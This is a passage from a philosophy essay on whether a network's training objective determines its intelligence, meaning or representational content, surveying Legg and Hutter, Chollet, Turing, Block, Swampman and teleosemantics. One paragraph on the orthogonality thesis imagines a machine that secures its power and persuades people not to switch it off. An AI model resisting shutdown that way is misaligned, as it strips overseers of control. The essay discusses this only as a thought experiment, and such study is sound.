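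The distinction is correct, but a network might predict "Burundi" by recalling a memorised phrase or by using something like a map. The nursery rhyme resembles only the memorised phrase. Shanahan considers the possibility that training has produced richer mechanisms, and replies that the model by itself still cannot check its words against the world. He thinks belief in the full sense requires such checking.

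Changing the system around the model might answer this objection, though changing the training objective would not. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes a series of systems, beginning with a bare model that does nothing until someone runs it. Next is a chatbot, which can hold a conversation, and then systems that can also take in images, retrieve web pages or control a robot. If you ask a simple chatbot whether the pot over there is full of water, it can't go and look, but a robot could. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as the systems gain such abilities.

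Grzankowski and colleagues presented Shanahan as a supporter of the "just next-token" view. Shanahan replied that he had never meant to reduce language models to prediction. He had written that many tasks requiring intelligence in people "can be reduced to next-token prediction", and now wished he had said "cast as" instead of "reduced to". He also regretted that his wording seemed to rule out calling the models intelligent.

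Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different argument in 2020, based on a distinction between the form of language and its meaning. Someone who studied a million pages in an unknown script, with no pictures and nobody to ask, might learn to predict the next sign without finding out that any of the signs referred to bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, summarise Bender and Koller as claiming that language models can't intend to refer to bats because the models have had no independent causal contact with bats.

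This is an objection to the training data. Training on the same pages with a different objective, such as filling in missing signs, would leave you just as unable to connect the signs to bats. Predicting the next token in a mixture of text and images would at least give you images to connect them to. Hussain and colleagues don't count Bender and Koller's argument as Justaism, because it identifies what the models supposedly lack.

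Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied that people often refer to things they have never encountered. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The claim is false, because Gödel proved it. But when Lucy repeats it, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. A language model also gets its words from text with a history of meaningful use.

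Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a very minimal intention of this kind might be necessary, and say they know of no clear argument that language models can have one, or that they can't.

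Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further than Bender and Koller. They argue that all the outputs of language models are literally meaningless, because meaning depends on the speaker's intentions and the models lack the necessary ones. If a person says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

Part of the argument is that the objective throughout training is to predict tokens, so any intentions the models have would be intentions to predict tokens. But natural selection favoured reproduction, and people still intend to do many other things. Rewards for whole answers also don't fit this description of training well, because there need not be a correct next token to predict.

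Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to the mechanism, because "bat" has the same list of numbers whichever meaning is relevant. This is true only when the text enters the network. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, attention can remove features related to animals from the list if "baseball" appears earlier. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply that any set of such lists could be interpreted in endless ways, but so could the activity of brain cells. They explain human understanding by internal units that correspond systematically to things and help to cause speech. Researchers can investigate whether a language model has such units, and the representation of the board inside Othello-GPT suggests that a predictor can have at least a primitive version. In any case, intelligence may not require meaningful output, since the moves of a chess program don't have literal meanings either.

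The difference between prediction and logic is the basis of another objection. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns each possible context a set of probabilities for what comes next:

κ(next token | last L tokens)

where L is the most tokens the model can take in at once. On this description, what looks like reasoning consists of regularities that the model has learned from its data.

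Describing a next-token predictor as a Markov kernel is accurate, but it doesn't show that the system can't reason. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts. No network could store separate probabilities for each, so it has to calculate them, and the description doesn't specify how. A program that proves theorems by writing each line from the lines before it could also be described as a Markov kernel, one that gives a single continuation a probability of 1.

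Højer's better point is that the training objective rewards a match with the data and doesn't enforce logical consistency. He suggests measuring consistency by rewording a problem without changing its logic and comparing the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model is asked whether a match is off, given that rain cancels it and that it is raining. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and "no" a probability of 0.05. When the two facts appear in the opposite order, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences, is then

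½ × (|0.95 − 0.85| + |0.05 − 0.15|) = 0.10

A perfectly consistent reasoner would score zero. Shanahan has a related worry. We can trust a theorem prover because its computation follows the rules of logic, but we would have to find a similar mechanism inside a language model to trust its reasoning in the same way.

This is partly an objection to the training objective, since a different one could reward consistency directly. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a model never reasons. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on the principle that rewording a choice shouldn't change a rational person's decision. Their experiments showed that it often does, yet we don't usually conclude that people can't reason. Højer proposes training small transformers on artificial data with a known logical structure to see how consistent they become, but reports no results.

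## What definitions of intelligence say about the constant model

Nearly everyone would agree that a network that only prints "A" isn't intelligent, but definitions of intelligence differ on why this constant model is excluded, and one well-known definition doesn't completely exclude it. Definitions also differ on whether the text model, the untrained model and a giant lookup table, which stores a good response to every situation, are intelligent.

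### Performance across many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The rewards define the goal, so the agent doesn't have to understand instructions.

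Their measure adds up how well a policy does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the policy, μ is an environment, and V is the policy's expected total reward there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

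Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The first rewards printing "A", and the other two reward actions that depend on what the agent observes. A constant policy that always prints "A" scores 1, 0 and 0. An adaptive policy scores 0.9 in each, because it loses a little reward while finding out what works.

constant policy: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ⅛ × 0 = 0.5

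adaptive policy: ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.9 + ⅛ × 0.9 = 0.7875

The constant policy scores above zero because the measure counts success whatever its cause. Some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does, and others happen to reward one fixed action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each other result a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess "one". If each coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, two heads come up in 81 percent of rounds and one head in 18 percent. An agent that notices this will switch to "two", while the constant policy will keep guessing "one" and lose most rounds.

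The score of 0.5 is much too high because the toy case has so few environments. For every environment that rewards only "A", there is another about as simple that rewards only "B", and likewise for every other token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, the constant model would succeed in one such environment and fail in the other 49,999.

A constant policy can also score well by luck. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and earns a much larger reward. All rewards halve each round. An agent that always climbs earns more than five times as much as one that always rests. Legg and Hutter point out that simple learners that consider only the next reward will usually rest, so they do worse here than a machine that always climbs.

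Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note, but the questioner has planned all along to shoot the player for saying "yes" to the thirteenth. A sensible player will say "yes" by then and be shot, while a machine that always says "no" survives. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, even when this goes wrong. They give simple environments more weight partly to reward, on average, agents that prefer simple explanations of what they have seen.

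The weights are the most questionable part of the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, as a reason for the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language, since it affects the length of the shortest program. If a different language swapped the weights of the first and third environments in the toy case, the constant policy's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.125. A mediocre adaptive policy that scored 0.5 in every environment would get 0.4375 in both languages, so the change of language would move it from below the constant policy to above it.

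Legg and Hutter admit that the choice of language can change the ranking. But they argue that it should matter little for highly intelligent machines, and that it doesn't affect their rankings of simple agents much either, as long as the language is a natural choice. No program can calculate K exactly, so the scores can only be approximate.

Legg and Hutter put an agent that acts at random at the bottom of their scale, above only agents that try to fail. The untrained model would probably score close to the random agent. The constant model can do worse than chance in some environments. For example, if an environment rewards the agent only for changing its action, a random agent with two actions gets about half the possible reward and a constant one gets nothing. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low because it could play only chess.

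The text model is harder to assess. Someone could give it a written record of earlier observations, actions and rewards and have it write the next action. It might find the pattern in the rewards, but it would be predicting how the record continues, and a record of bad play usually continues with more bad play. It would still probably score well above the constant model, whose actions can't depend on rewards.

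### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. Developers can "buy" skill at a task by building in knowledge or adding training data, without making the system any better at dealing with the unfamiliar. He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

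value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the relevant information that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It measures how much of the solution needed in the final test is missing from the system's starting state and the simplest solution that works in training.

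When a network learns to print "A", the simplest solution in training is "print A", which also works in the test. The generalisation difficulty is therefore 0, and so is the whole fraction, even if the network prints perfectly. On a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6, suppose two learners both reach a skill of 1 with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2, while the other needs 0.5 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so the faster learner counts as twice as intelligent on that task.

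Chollet applies this measure to the learning system, which includes the training procedure, and not to the finished network (the skill program). He imagines an engineer who works out the answer to an IQ question and writes the solution as a program. The intelligence behind the program's correct answer was the engineer's, and Chollet thinks the program itself is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. We can treat a person's skill at chess as a sign of intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess and a good player must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't assume the same about a machine that acquired its skill in another way.

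This lets us credit the learner that produced the constant model without crediting the model itself. The same learner could have produced the text model from other data, and its intelligence depends on how efficiently it can learn a range of tasks. Printing "A" shows only what the engineers asked for this time. The constant model's frozen weights are the result of that learning. The untrained model is different because its random weights are part of the learner's starting state.

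*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that defining intelligence as learning efficiency moves attention from the results of training to the process and the architecture responsible for it. The objective used for a particular network then matters much less, but the frozen text model awkwardly counts as no more intelligent than the frozen constant model.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) avoids this consequence by distinguishing the useful structure a system already has from how efficiently it acquires more. A deployed system that has stopped learning has zero acquisition efficiency, "not zero intelligence". The human equivalent might be a mathematician who can no longer form lasting memories but can still prove theorems, and it would be strange to say that she had lost all her intelligence.

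Chollet could reply that he offered his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition. He could also add that the mathematician still adapts to each new problem. The same may be true of the text model, which can pick up a new task from examples in its input even though its weights are frozen. If we count it as a learner, the weights are its priors and the examples are its experience. It would get little credit for translating French, since its weights already contain most of what it needs, but more for solving a puzzle unlike anything in its training data.

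The constant model would still score zero, because it cannot learn from any input. A giant lookup table would also score zero, because it already contains the complete solution to every task and has nothing left to generalise.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but treats this efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. This seems to me to match ordinary usage, since people call both quick learners and deep thinkers intelligent.

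In Chollet's ARC test, the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, usually from about three examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet's guidelines partly address this problem by requiring evidence that success on a test predicts success at real tasks, but someone still has to gather that evidence and choose which tasks matter.

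### Turing's test and Block's machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed to judge machines by conversation. If human judges exchange typed messages with a machine and a person and can't tell which is which, they should conclude that the machine is intelligent. The constant model would fail on its first reply. The untrained model would fail almost as quickly, because it would produce gibberish. The text model might pass in a short conversation if someone formatted its input as a transcript, though without post-training it could easily start writing the judge's lines too.

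Legg and Hutter object that the Turing test measures how human a machine seems. To pass, a machine may have to make typing errors and pretend to be bad at arithmetic. *On the Measure of Intelligence* adds that the test leaves the definition of intelligence to judges who don't have a clear one. A defender could reply that passing a long and searching version of the test would be enough to show that a machine is intelligent, even if some intelligent machines might fail it.

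The philosopher Ned Block attacked this claim in 1981 with a thought experiment, which Grzankowski (2024) explains in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*. A conversation of limited length has only finitely many sensible opening sentences, and each has only finitely many sensible replies. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored all of them. At each turn, the machine finds the entry that matches the conversation so far and prints the reply. It would pass the test, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence.

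The table would be too large to build. If a judge could choose among a million sentences at each of ten turns, it would need 10⁶⁰ entries for the last turn alone, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. We can therefore safely assume that any actual machine that converses well does something cleverer than look up its replies. But this doesn't answer Block's argument that good conversation and intelligence are different things, because he only needs the machine to be possible in principle.

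Legg and Hutter reply that a giant table is intelligent by their definition if it solves a huge range of problems, because they don't care how a machine succeeds. A large enough table could score as close as you like to any agent on their measure. To build it, you would choose enough environments to cover nearly all the weight, let the agent run until it had collected nearly all the reward available to it, and store its action for every possible history up to that point. The machine's behaviour changes even though the entries are fixed, because each new observation leads to a different entry. The constant model is like a table with "A" in every entry.

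Whether one accepts this reply depends on how one wants to use the word "intelligent". Someone choosing a machine to run a factory may reasonably care only about results, but a person who wants to know whether the machine is thinking at all will probably side with Block.

Legg and Hutter describe a proposal by Mahoney to replace Turing's test with text compression. This test is nearly the same as the text model's training objective, because a program has to predict text well to compress it well. When they wrote in 2007, the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people could reach about 1 bit by using their knowledge of the world.

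By this standard, training made the constant model worse. In the earlier example with 27 tokens and a bias of 20 for "A", its loss would be nearly 29 bits on every character other than "A". A network that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of only about 4.75 bits per character, and the untrained model might do almost as well. The text model would do very well because it was trained on the same task that this standard tests.

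Legg and Hutter criticize the proposal because a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. A young child knows a great deal about getting around in the world, but this knowledge would hardly help to compress an encyclopedia. Mahoney's supporters could answer that dialogue can replace the encyclopedia, and Legg and Hutter accept that extremely good compression of dialogue would imply the ability to pass the Turing test. But Block's objection would then apply again.

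### Looking inside

Grzankowski argues that researchers have to examine how a system produces its behaviour. He criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 a wide range of problems and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. They based their tests partly on psychological research into people and animals. Grzankowski points out that when a child or a crow passes such a test, we already have good reason to think that its brain resembles an adult human's in relevant ways. We lack that background knowledge about a language model, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence.

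One reply is that GPT-4, unlike Block's machine, is flexible and can handle requests that nobody scripted. Grzankowski thinks flexibility isn't enough. He uses Bender and Koller's story of an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering them, without knowing that "coconut" refers to anything. It learns and adapts, but what the messages mean doesn't influence its replies.

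Grzankowski uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's account to explain what such an influence would be. Suppose a state in an animal's brain reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. If the state comes to trigger reaching because reaching at those times tends to get the animal food, then the state represents fruit, and the animal reaches partly because of what the state represents. A network could acquire states like this through training, without an engineer assigning them a meaning.

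Grzankowski compares two networks, GPT-2 Small and Othello-GPT. When a sentence says that John and Mary went shopping and stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small can supply "Mary". Researchers found that it does this, roughly, by listing the names, removing any that occur twice and outputting the one that is left. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process because it ignores who is giving and the fact that people rarely give things to themselves. Othello-GPT has been interpreted as using an internal representation of the board to choose legal moves. If that interpretation is correct, he thinks the network shows a real spark of intelligence, though perhaps not enough to call it an intelligent player.

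On this view the constant model has no intelligence, because no internal state that depends on the input affects what it prints. The muted model, which had learned to predict text before engineers trained it to print "A", may still have states that track grammar or facts. Those states no longer guide its output, so it would seem to lack intelligence too until someone removed whatever was blocking them.

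It isn't obvious, however, why removing repeated names should count as dumb. Calling it that risks the Redescription Fallacy, because individual brain cells look dumb too. Grzankowski admits that he can't give necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence. His best reply would be that the shortcut leaves out information that anyone who understood the sentence would use. This omission can also show in behaviour. In "John called Mary. John was thirsty, so Mary gave the milk to", both names occur twice, so the rule has nothing left to output. Carefully chosen tests can therefore expose many poor mechanisms from the outside, though not Block's machine, whose table has the right answer to every test.

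### Attempting, failing and revising

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, also define intelligence by process, but on a larger scale than Grzankowski does. They argue that intelligence is the activity of trying something, meeting resistance, changing one's view of the problem and trying again. A finished proof is only a trace of that activity, because it leaves out the approaches that failed.

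They distinguish three ways in which a machine can match a person. Weak equivalence means that the outputs match, and hard equivalence that the machine uses the same algorithm on the same basic operations. Between them is strong equivalence, which requires the two processes to share seven features:

- producing and revising attempts;
- returning to the same material over time;
- tolerating uncertainty;
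- responding to feedback from the material;
- judging which problems are worth solving;
- answering to other people;
- being changed by the work.

None of these requires a human brain. A swarm of honeybees looking for a nest site, for example, sends out scouts, compares sites and commits to one only as evidence builds up.

Richardson and colleagues use a language model called Centaur to show how closely a system's outputs can match people's without the process people use. Its developers trained it further on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted people's choices better than models designed for the individual tasks. But it often still fit those choices when researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading, so it had apparently learned what people choose without using the meaning of the instructions.

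The constant model has none of the seven features, and neither does a lookup table, even one that matches a person's answers perfectly. The text model doesn't make and reject attempts before producing a continuation, unless someone has it write the attempts out and they help it reach the answer. Richardson and colleagues assessed nine kinds of systems built around language models and found that all of them carried out some trial and revision, though reasoning models did so only on hard tasks. Seven of the nine also responded to feedback from the material they worked on. None had any of the other five features, and a person had set the objective for each.

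Training complicates the verdict on the constant model. Richardson and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning is partly an instance of the same cycle. If engineers used rewards to train the constant model, it would output various letters, most of which would fail, before settling on "A". By their criterion, this process would involve a little intelligence, but only until the network had nothing left to correct.

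One objection is that some intelligent acts involve no failed attempts. A chess master may see a winning move at once, while a beginner tries and rejects a dozen moves before finding it. The beginner has gone through more of the process, but we would hardly call them the more intelligent player. Richardson and colleagues can reply that the master's judgement came from years of attempts and revisions. That is plausible, but it counts past corrections as relevant to intelligence, and a trained network also had many errors corrected during training. Whether those corrections still matter once the system is finished is a separate question.

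They also suggest how to measure the features. For example, a tester could give people and machines a problem that lacks the information needed to solve it, and see who notices. Another test introduces new information halfway through a task. A solver that went through more of the process could score higher than one with a better answer. Such tests would help show how a system deals with unfamiliar problems, but it seems odd to let the process outweigh the answer entirely when judging the solver's intelligence.

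### Worthless goals and undemanding ones

None of these definitions excludes the constant model just because printing "A" is pointless. How useful an objective is doesn't determine how hard it is to meet. A network that must print "A" if White can force checkmate in five moves from a given chess position, and "B" otherwise, has a demanding objective even if nobody will ever read the output. Keeping a refrigerator full of vaccines at the right temperature is valuable, but a mechanism as simple as a thermostat can do it.

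The paperclip machine illustrates the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Similarly, a machine could have the final goal of keeping the letter "A" on a screen for as long as possible. It might study engineering to keep the screen working, secure its electricity supply and persuade people not to switch it off. All of this would take great intelligence, although the goal is as silly as the constant model's objective.

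The constant model only has to produce the next "A", and would keep doing so even if someone were about to unplug it, whereas the imagined machine has to control what happens to the screen in the future. Nothing suggests that training a network to print "A" would produce such a machine, since the loss doesn't reward protecting the screen.

Some critics of the thesis think that intelligence includes the ability to evaluate one's goals, so a machine that never questioned the value of paperclips would lack part of it. Richardson and colleagues give this idea some support, because they count judging which problems are worth solving as part of cognition. Other critics hold that there are moral truths, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise them and be moved to act on them. Still others accept that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible but deny that this tells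 us much about the machines people will build.

Defenders can reply to the first two groups that the thesis concerns skill at finding means to an end, and that a machine could have this skill without caring about morality. Legg and Hutter measure something close to this skill, because the reward comes from the environment and the agent gets no credit for questioning it. The definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* is less neutral because it gives each task a value, and someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence can assign zero value to tasks that have nothing to do with human life. But even under this definition, a paperclip machine would get credit for learning chemistry or logistics efficiently, whatever it wanted them for. The thesis doesn't predict what people will build, so defenders can accept claims about that.

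The constant model has almost no skill at reaching goals and can't judge them, so for this model it makes no difference whether intelligence is only skill at reaching goals or also includes judging them. The choice of definition matters more for the other systems. The table's entries for the text model are the least certain because they depend on how someone sets it up.

| Definition or test | Constant model | Text model | Untrained model | Giant lookup table |
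|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across environments | Very low, but above zero | Probably much higher | Very low, near a random agent | Nearly as high as any agent it copies |
| *On the Measure of Intelligence*: efficiency at learning | None | None as a finished program, some if it learns from its input | Part of the learner's starting state | None, since it already has the answers |
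| Turing: conversation | Fails | Might pass briefly | Fails | Passes |
| Mahoney: text compression | Worse than even guessing | Very good | Close to even guessing | Very good if it stores the right probabilities |
| Grzankowski: meaning guides behaviour | No | Depends on the mechanism behind each ability | No | No |
| Richardson and colleagues: attempting, failing and revising | No, except briefly in training | Little, unless it works through attempts | No | No |

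## Whether a finished system's history matters

Suppose two files contain the weights of a large network and are identical, bit for bit. Engineers made one, the trained file, by training the text model. A random number generator made the other, the chance file. With 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, the probability of such a match is one divided by a number with nearly 34 billion digits, so it will never happen. But the two files differ only in their past, so the case is a clean test of constitutive dependence, the claim that a system's training objective is part of what makes it intelligent or not.

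Given the same input on the same computer, both files give every token the same probability, so they would get the same score on any exam. A probe that reads a fact off one network's activations would also read it off the other's, and every intervention would have the same effect on both. If the chance file lacks something, it must be because of how it came to exist.

A file produced by chance might have no purpose but still have abilities. A scrap of metal that happens to be shaped like your front-door key will open your door, although nobody made it for that. Solving problems seems similar, since it depends on what the file can do. But when the file produces the word "Paris", it is less obvious that the word refers to a city.

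### Swampman

Philosophers have argued about a similar case since 1987, when Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, seems to greet his friends in English and appears to write philosophy, and nobody notices any difference.

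Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He also can't mean by "house" what Davidson meant, because he never learned the word in a setting that would give it that meaning. Davidson concluded that Swampman had no thoughts at all.

One could say the same about the chance file. The trained file gives "Virginia Woolf" a high probability as the author of *A Room of One's Own* because it was trained on text that people wrote about her. The chance file gives her the same probability by coincidence. We might hesitate to say that the chance file knows who wrote the book, because we don't usually count a lucky guess as knowledge. But luck was involved only in how the file came to exist, not in each answer, and once it exists it is as reliable as the trained file.

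Davidson's argument concerns thought and meaning, and is harder to apply to ability. Someone who agrees that Swampman has never met Davidson's friends could still expect him to play chess as well as Davidson did.

### Content as a product of selection

According to teleosemantics, a family of theories, what a state represents depends on what evolution or learning selected it for. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of toads, whose brains have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states were better at hunting flies, so natural selection favoured them. On these theories, the states represent what they do because of that history.

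The main attraction of teleosemantics is that it explains mistakes. If a toad has a certain internal state because that state helped its ancestors catch flies, we can say the state is mistaken when a speck of dirt triggers it. If the state represented whatever caused it, the toad could never be wrong, because the state would correctly represent the dirt.

The theory implies that Swampman's states have no content, and neither do the states of the chance file. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the main versions of the theory, accepted this consequence for an accidental double of a person. She added that the double wouldn't strictly have a heart either, because nothing had selected the thing in its chest for pumping blood.

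On this theory, the trained file can have content only if training counts as selection. Gradient descent tends to preserve weight patterns that reduce errors and remove those that increase them. A pattern is therefore in the finished network partly because it reduced errors during training, and this gives it a function. In Othello-GPT, for example, the patterns that track the discs are there because tracking discs helped to predict legal moves.

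Goldstein and Levinstein point out a "crucial disanalogy" between gradient descent and evolution. Mutations are random, and natural selection works on the results, whereas gradient descent calculates which change would help and makes it. They think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes give us a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it. This seems right, since a breeder who could edit genes directly would still be giving cattle their traits for a purpose.

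A more serious difference may be that evolution works by copying, as when successful toads have offspring, while gradient descent keeps adjusting a single network. A theory that ties functions to reproduction would therefore have trouble accounting for functions acquired through training. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some prominent theories allow learning alone to supply the necessary history, and training is at least something like learning.

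Even so, some features of a trained network would have no function. A network's random starting preferences for particular tokens can leave traces after training. If those traces never lowered the loss, they have no function, just as the thumping noise of a heart has none. In the constant model, training selected almost only features that raise the score of "A". According to teleosemantics, a network with such a trivial objective has hardly anything to represent.

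### What next-token prediction selects for

The text model's objective was much more demanding, but it was still about text. A state that helps the model predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" could represent a fact about France or only a fact about which words follow which.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, after an older puzzle about symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown words. A language model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and these also seem to relate only to one another. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning favoured it for carrying that information.

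They think a language model can meet the first condition through the people who wrote its training data, just as most people can talk about enriched uranium only because they heard of it from others. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) raises the difficulty that people often talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But text can still carry general information, such as that coconuts grow on palm trees, even if the writer was nowhere near a coconut.

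The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it serves by doing so. The proximate function concerns only language, but post-training can add an ultimate function that concerns the world. When developers train a chatbot on human preferences, they often ask raters to favour truthful answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. If the chatbot then says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it has failed to perform a function its training gave it, so we can call the answer a misrepresentation and not just an improbable string of words.

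One problem is that raters can reward only what they believe. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reward the mistake, so perhaps the chatbot's function is to say what raters will accept. Checkable rewards make a better case, because a program's test results don't depend on anyone's opinion, and neither did the nourishment that the toad's ancestors got from flies.

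More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the moves. They also suggest that a model can acquire a temporary function from its input. For example, someone might show it the numerical codes for a few colours and ask for the code of another. The right answer depends on the colour, and the model has to learn the task from the examples. If they are right, even the chance file could acquire a little content the first time someone used it this way.

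Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the training objective as more important than the senses. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. This network would connect the word "dog" with the look and sound of dogs. But it would still only be predicting the next item in a sequence, so they don't think the recordings alone would solve its grounding problem. They reach a similar conclusion about SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The language model was never trained on the robot's successes and failures, so in their view the robot's body does nothing to connect the model's states to apples.

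This is nearly the reverse of Bender and Koller's objection, which concerned the data. It also has an awkward result for CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states are about anything beyond patterns in pictures and text, because its objective does not require truth. Yet whether "a dog on a beach" fits a photograph usually depends on whether there was a dog on the beach. That seems at least as much a fact about the world as whether a move in Othello is legal.

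Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, rejects the appeal to post-training. He agrees that pretraining doesn't select states for representing the world, because a network could learn to predict text, probably very well, in an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing. But GPT-3 was already impressive without post-training, so he considers that stage marginal and argues that it would be odd if a network's states had no content until then.

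The argument from marginality is weaker than it was in 2024. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that later training has become increasingly central to what language models can do. A small change can also give something a new purpose, as Play-Doh's history suggests.

The artificial language shows that the objective can't connect a network to the world without suitable data. But the text model's data came from people describing the world, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict what those people wrote. Natural selection similarly favoured toads that left more offspring, and their fly-detecting states were only a means to that end. Teleosemanticists still say that those states are about prey. The same reasoning should allow a network's states to be about the world, even though the loss measured only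 how well it predicted tokens.

It is still hard to tell whether a particular state is about the world or about words. Researchers have found that a language model's activations for colour words are arranged a little like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. Williams argues that such resemblances are too easy to find to prove much, and that they matter only if the system uses them to succeed at a task. In a rat's brain, for example, place cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses the connections between these cells to find the shortest way to a goal. If that is right, the resemblance between the cells' activity and the layout of the places helps to explain why the rat reaches its goal.

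The text model succeeds when it gets words right. Similar colours may have names that appear in similar sentences, and the network may be using the pattern of the sentences. The network's resemblance to the pattern of the colours would then be a by-product. Williams regards it as an open empirical possibility that models trained only on text represent the world. Researchers could test this by looking for cases where the two patterns differ and checking which one explains the network's successes.

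### Meaningful words without meaningful thoughts

Grindrod argues that a language model's sentences can have meaning even if its internal states have none, because people have already given the words meaning. He adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers of "Aristotle" could meet Aristotle and add to what people knew about him. Everyone alive today is only a consumer of the name, but we still use it to talk about him. On this view, a language model is a consumer of every name.

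Millikan's theory of language leads to a similar conclusion. People keep reusing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and a particular use has the word's meaning if this usefulness helps explain why the word appeared again. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to form a sentence. The trail has no meaning because the history of those words played no part in producing it. Grindrod thinks that language models differ from the ant because training made them sensitive to the reasons why people use words where they do. He doesn't extend this to a model that predicts each word only from the one before it, because its analysis of language is too shallow. So even on this view the objective isn't sufficient unless the network learns enough from it.

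By this standard, the chance file is in the same position as the ant. It would produce the same sentences about Aristotle as the trained file, but nobody's use of his name helped to determine its weights. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) seems to imply the same verdict. It holds that any reference in language models arises because human practice leaves traces in text, which training can turn into stable numerical relations. The chance file has the same relations, but they did not come from those traces.

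This might change if people started using the chance file. Grindrod mentions a proposal that what happens after someone says a word can help determine what the word referred to. If people asked the chance file about Aristotle, and the conversation continued sensibly, its use of the name might come to refer to him.

### Objectives and agency

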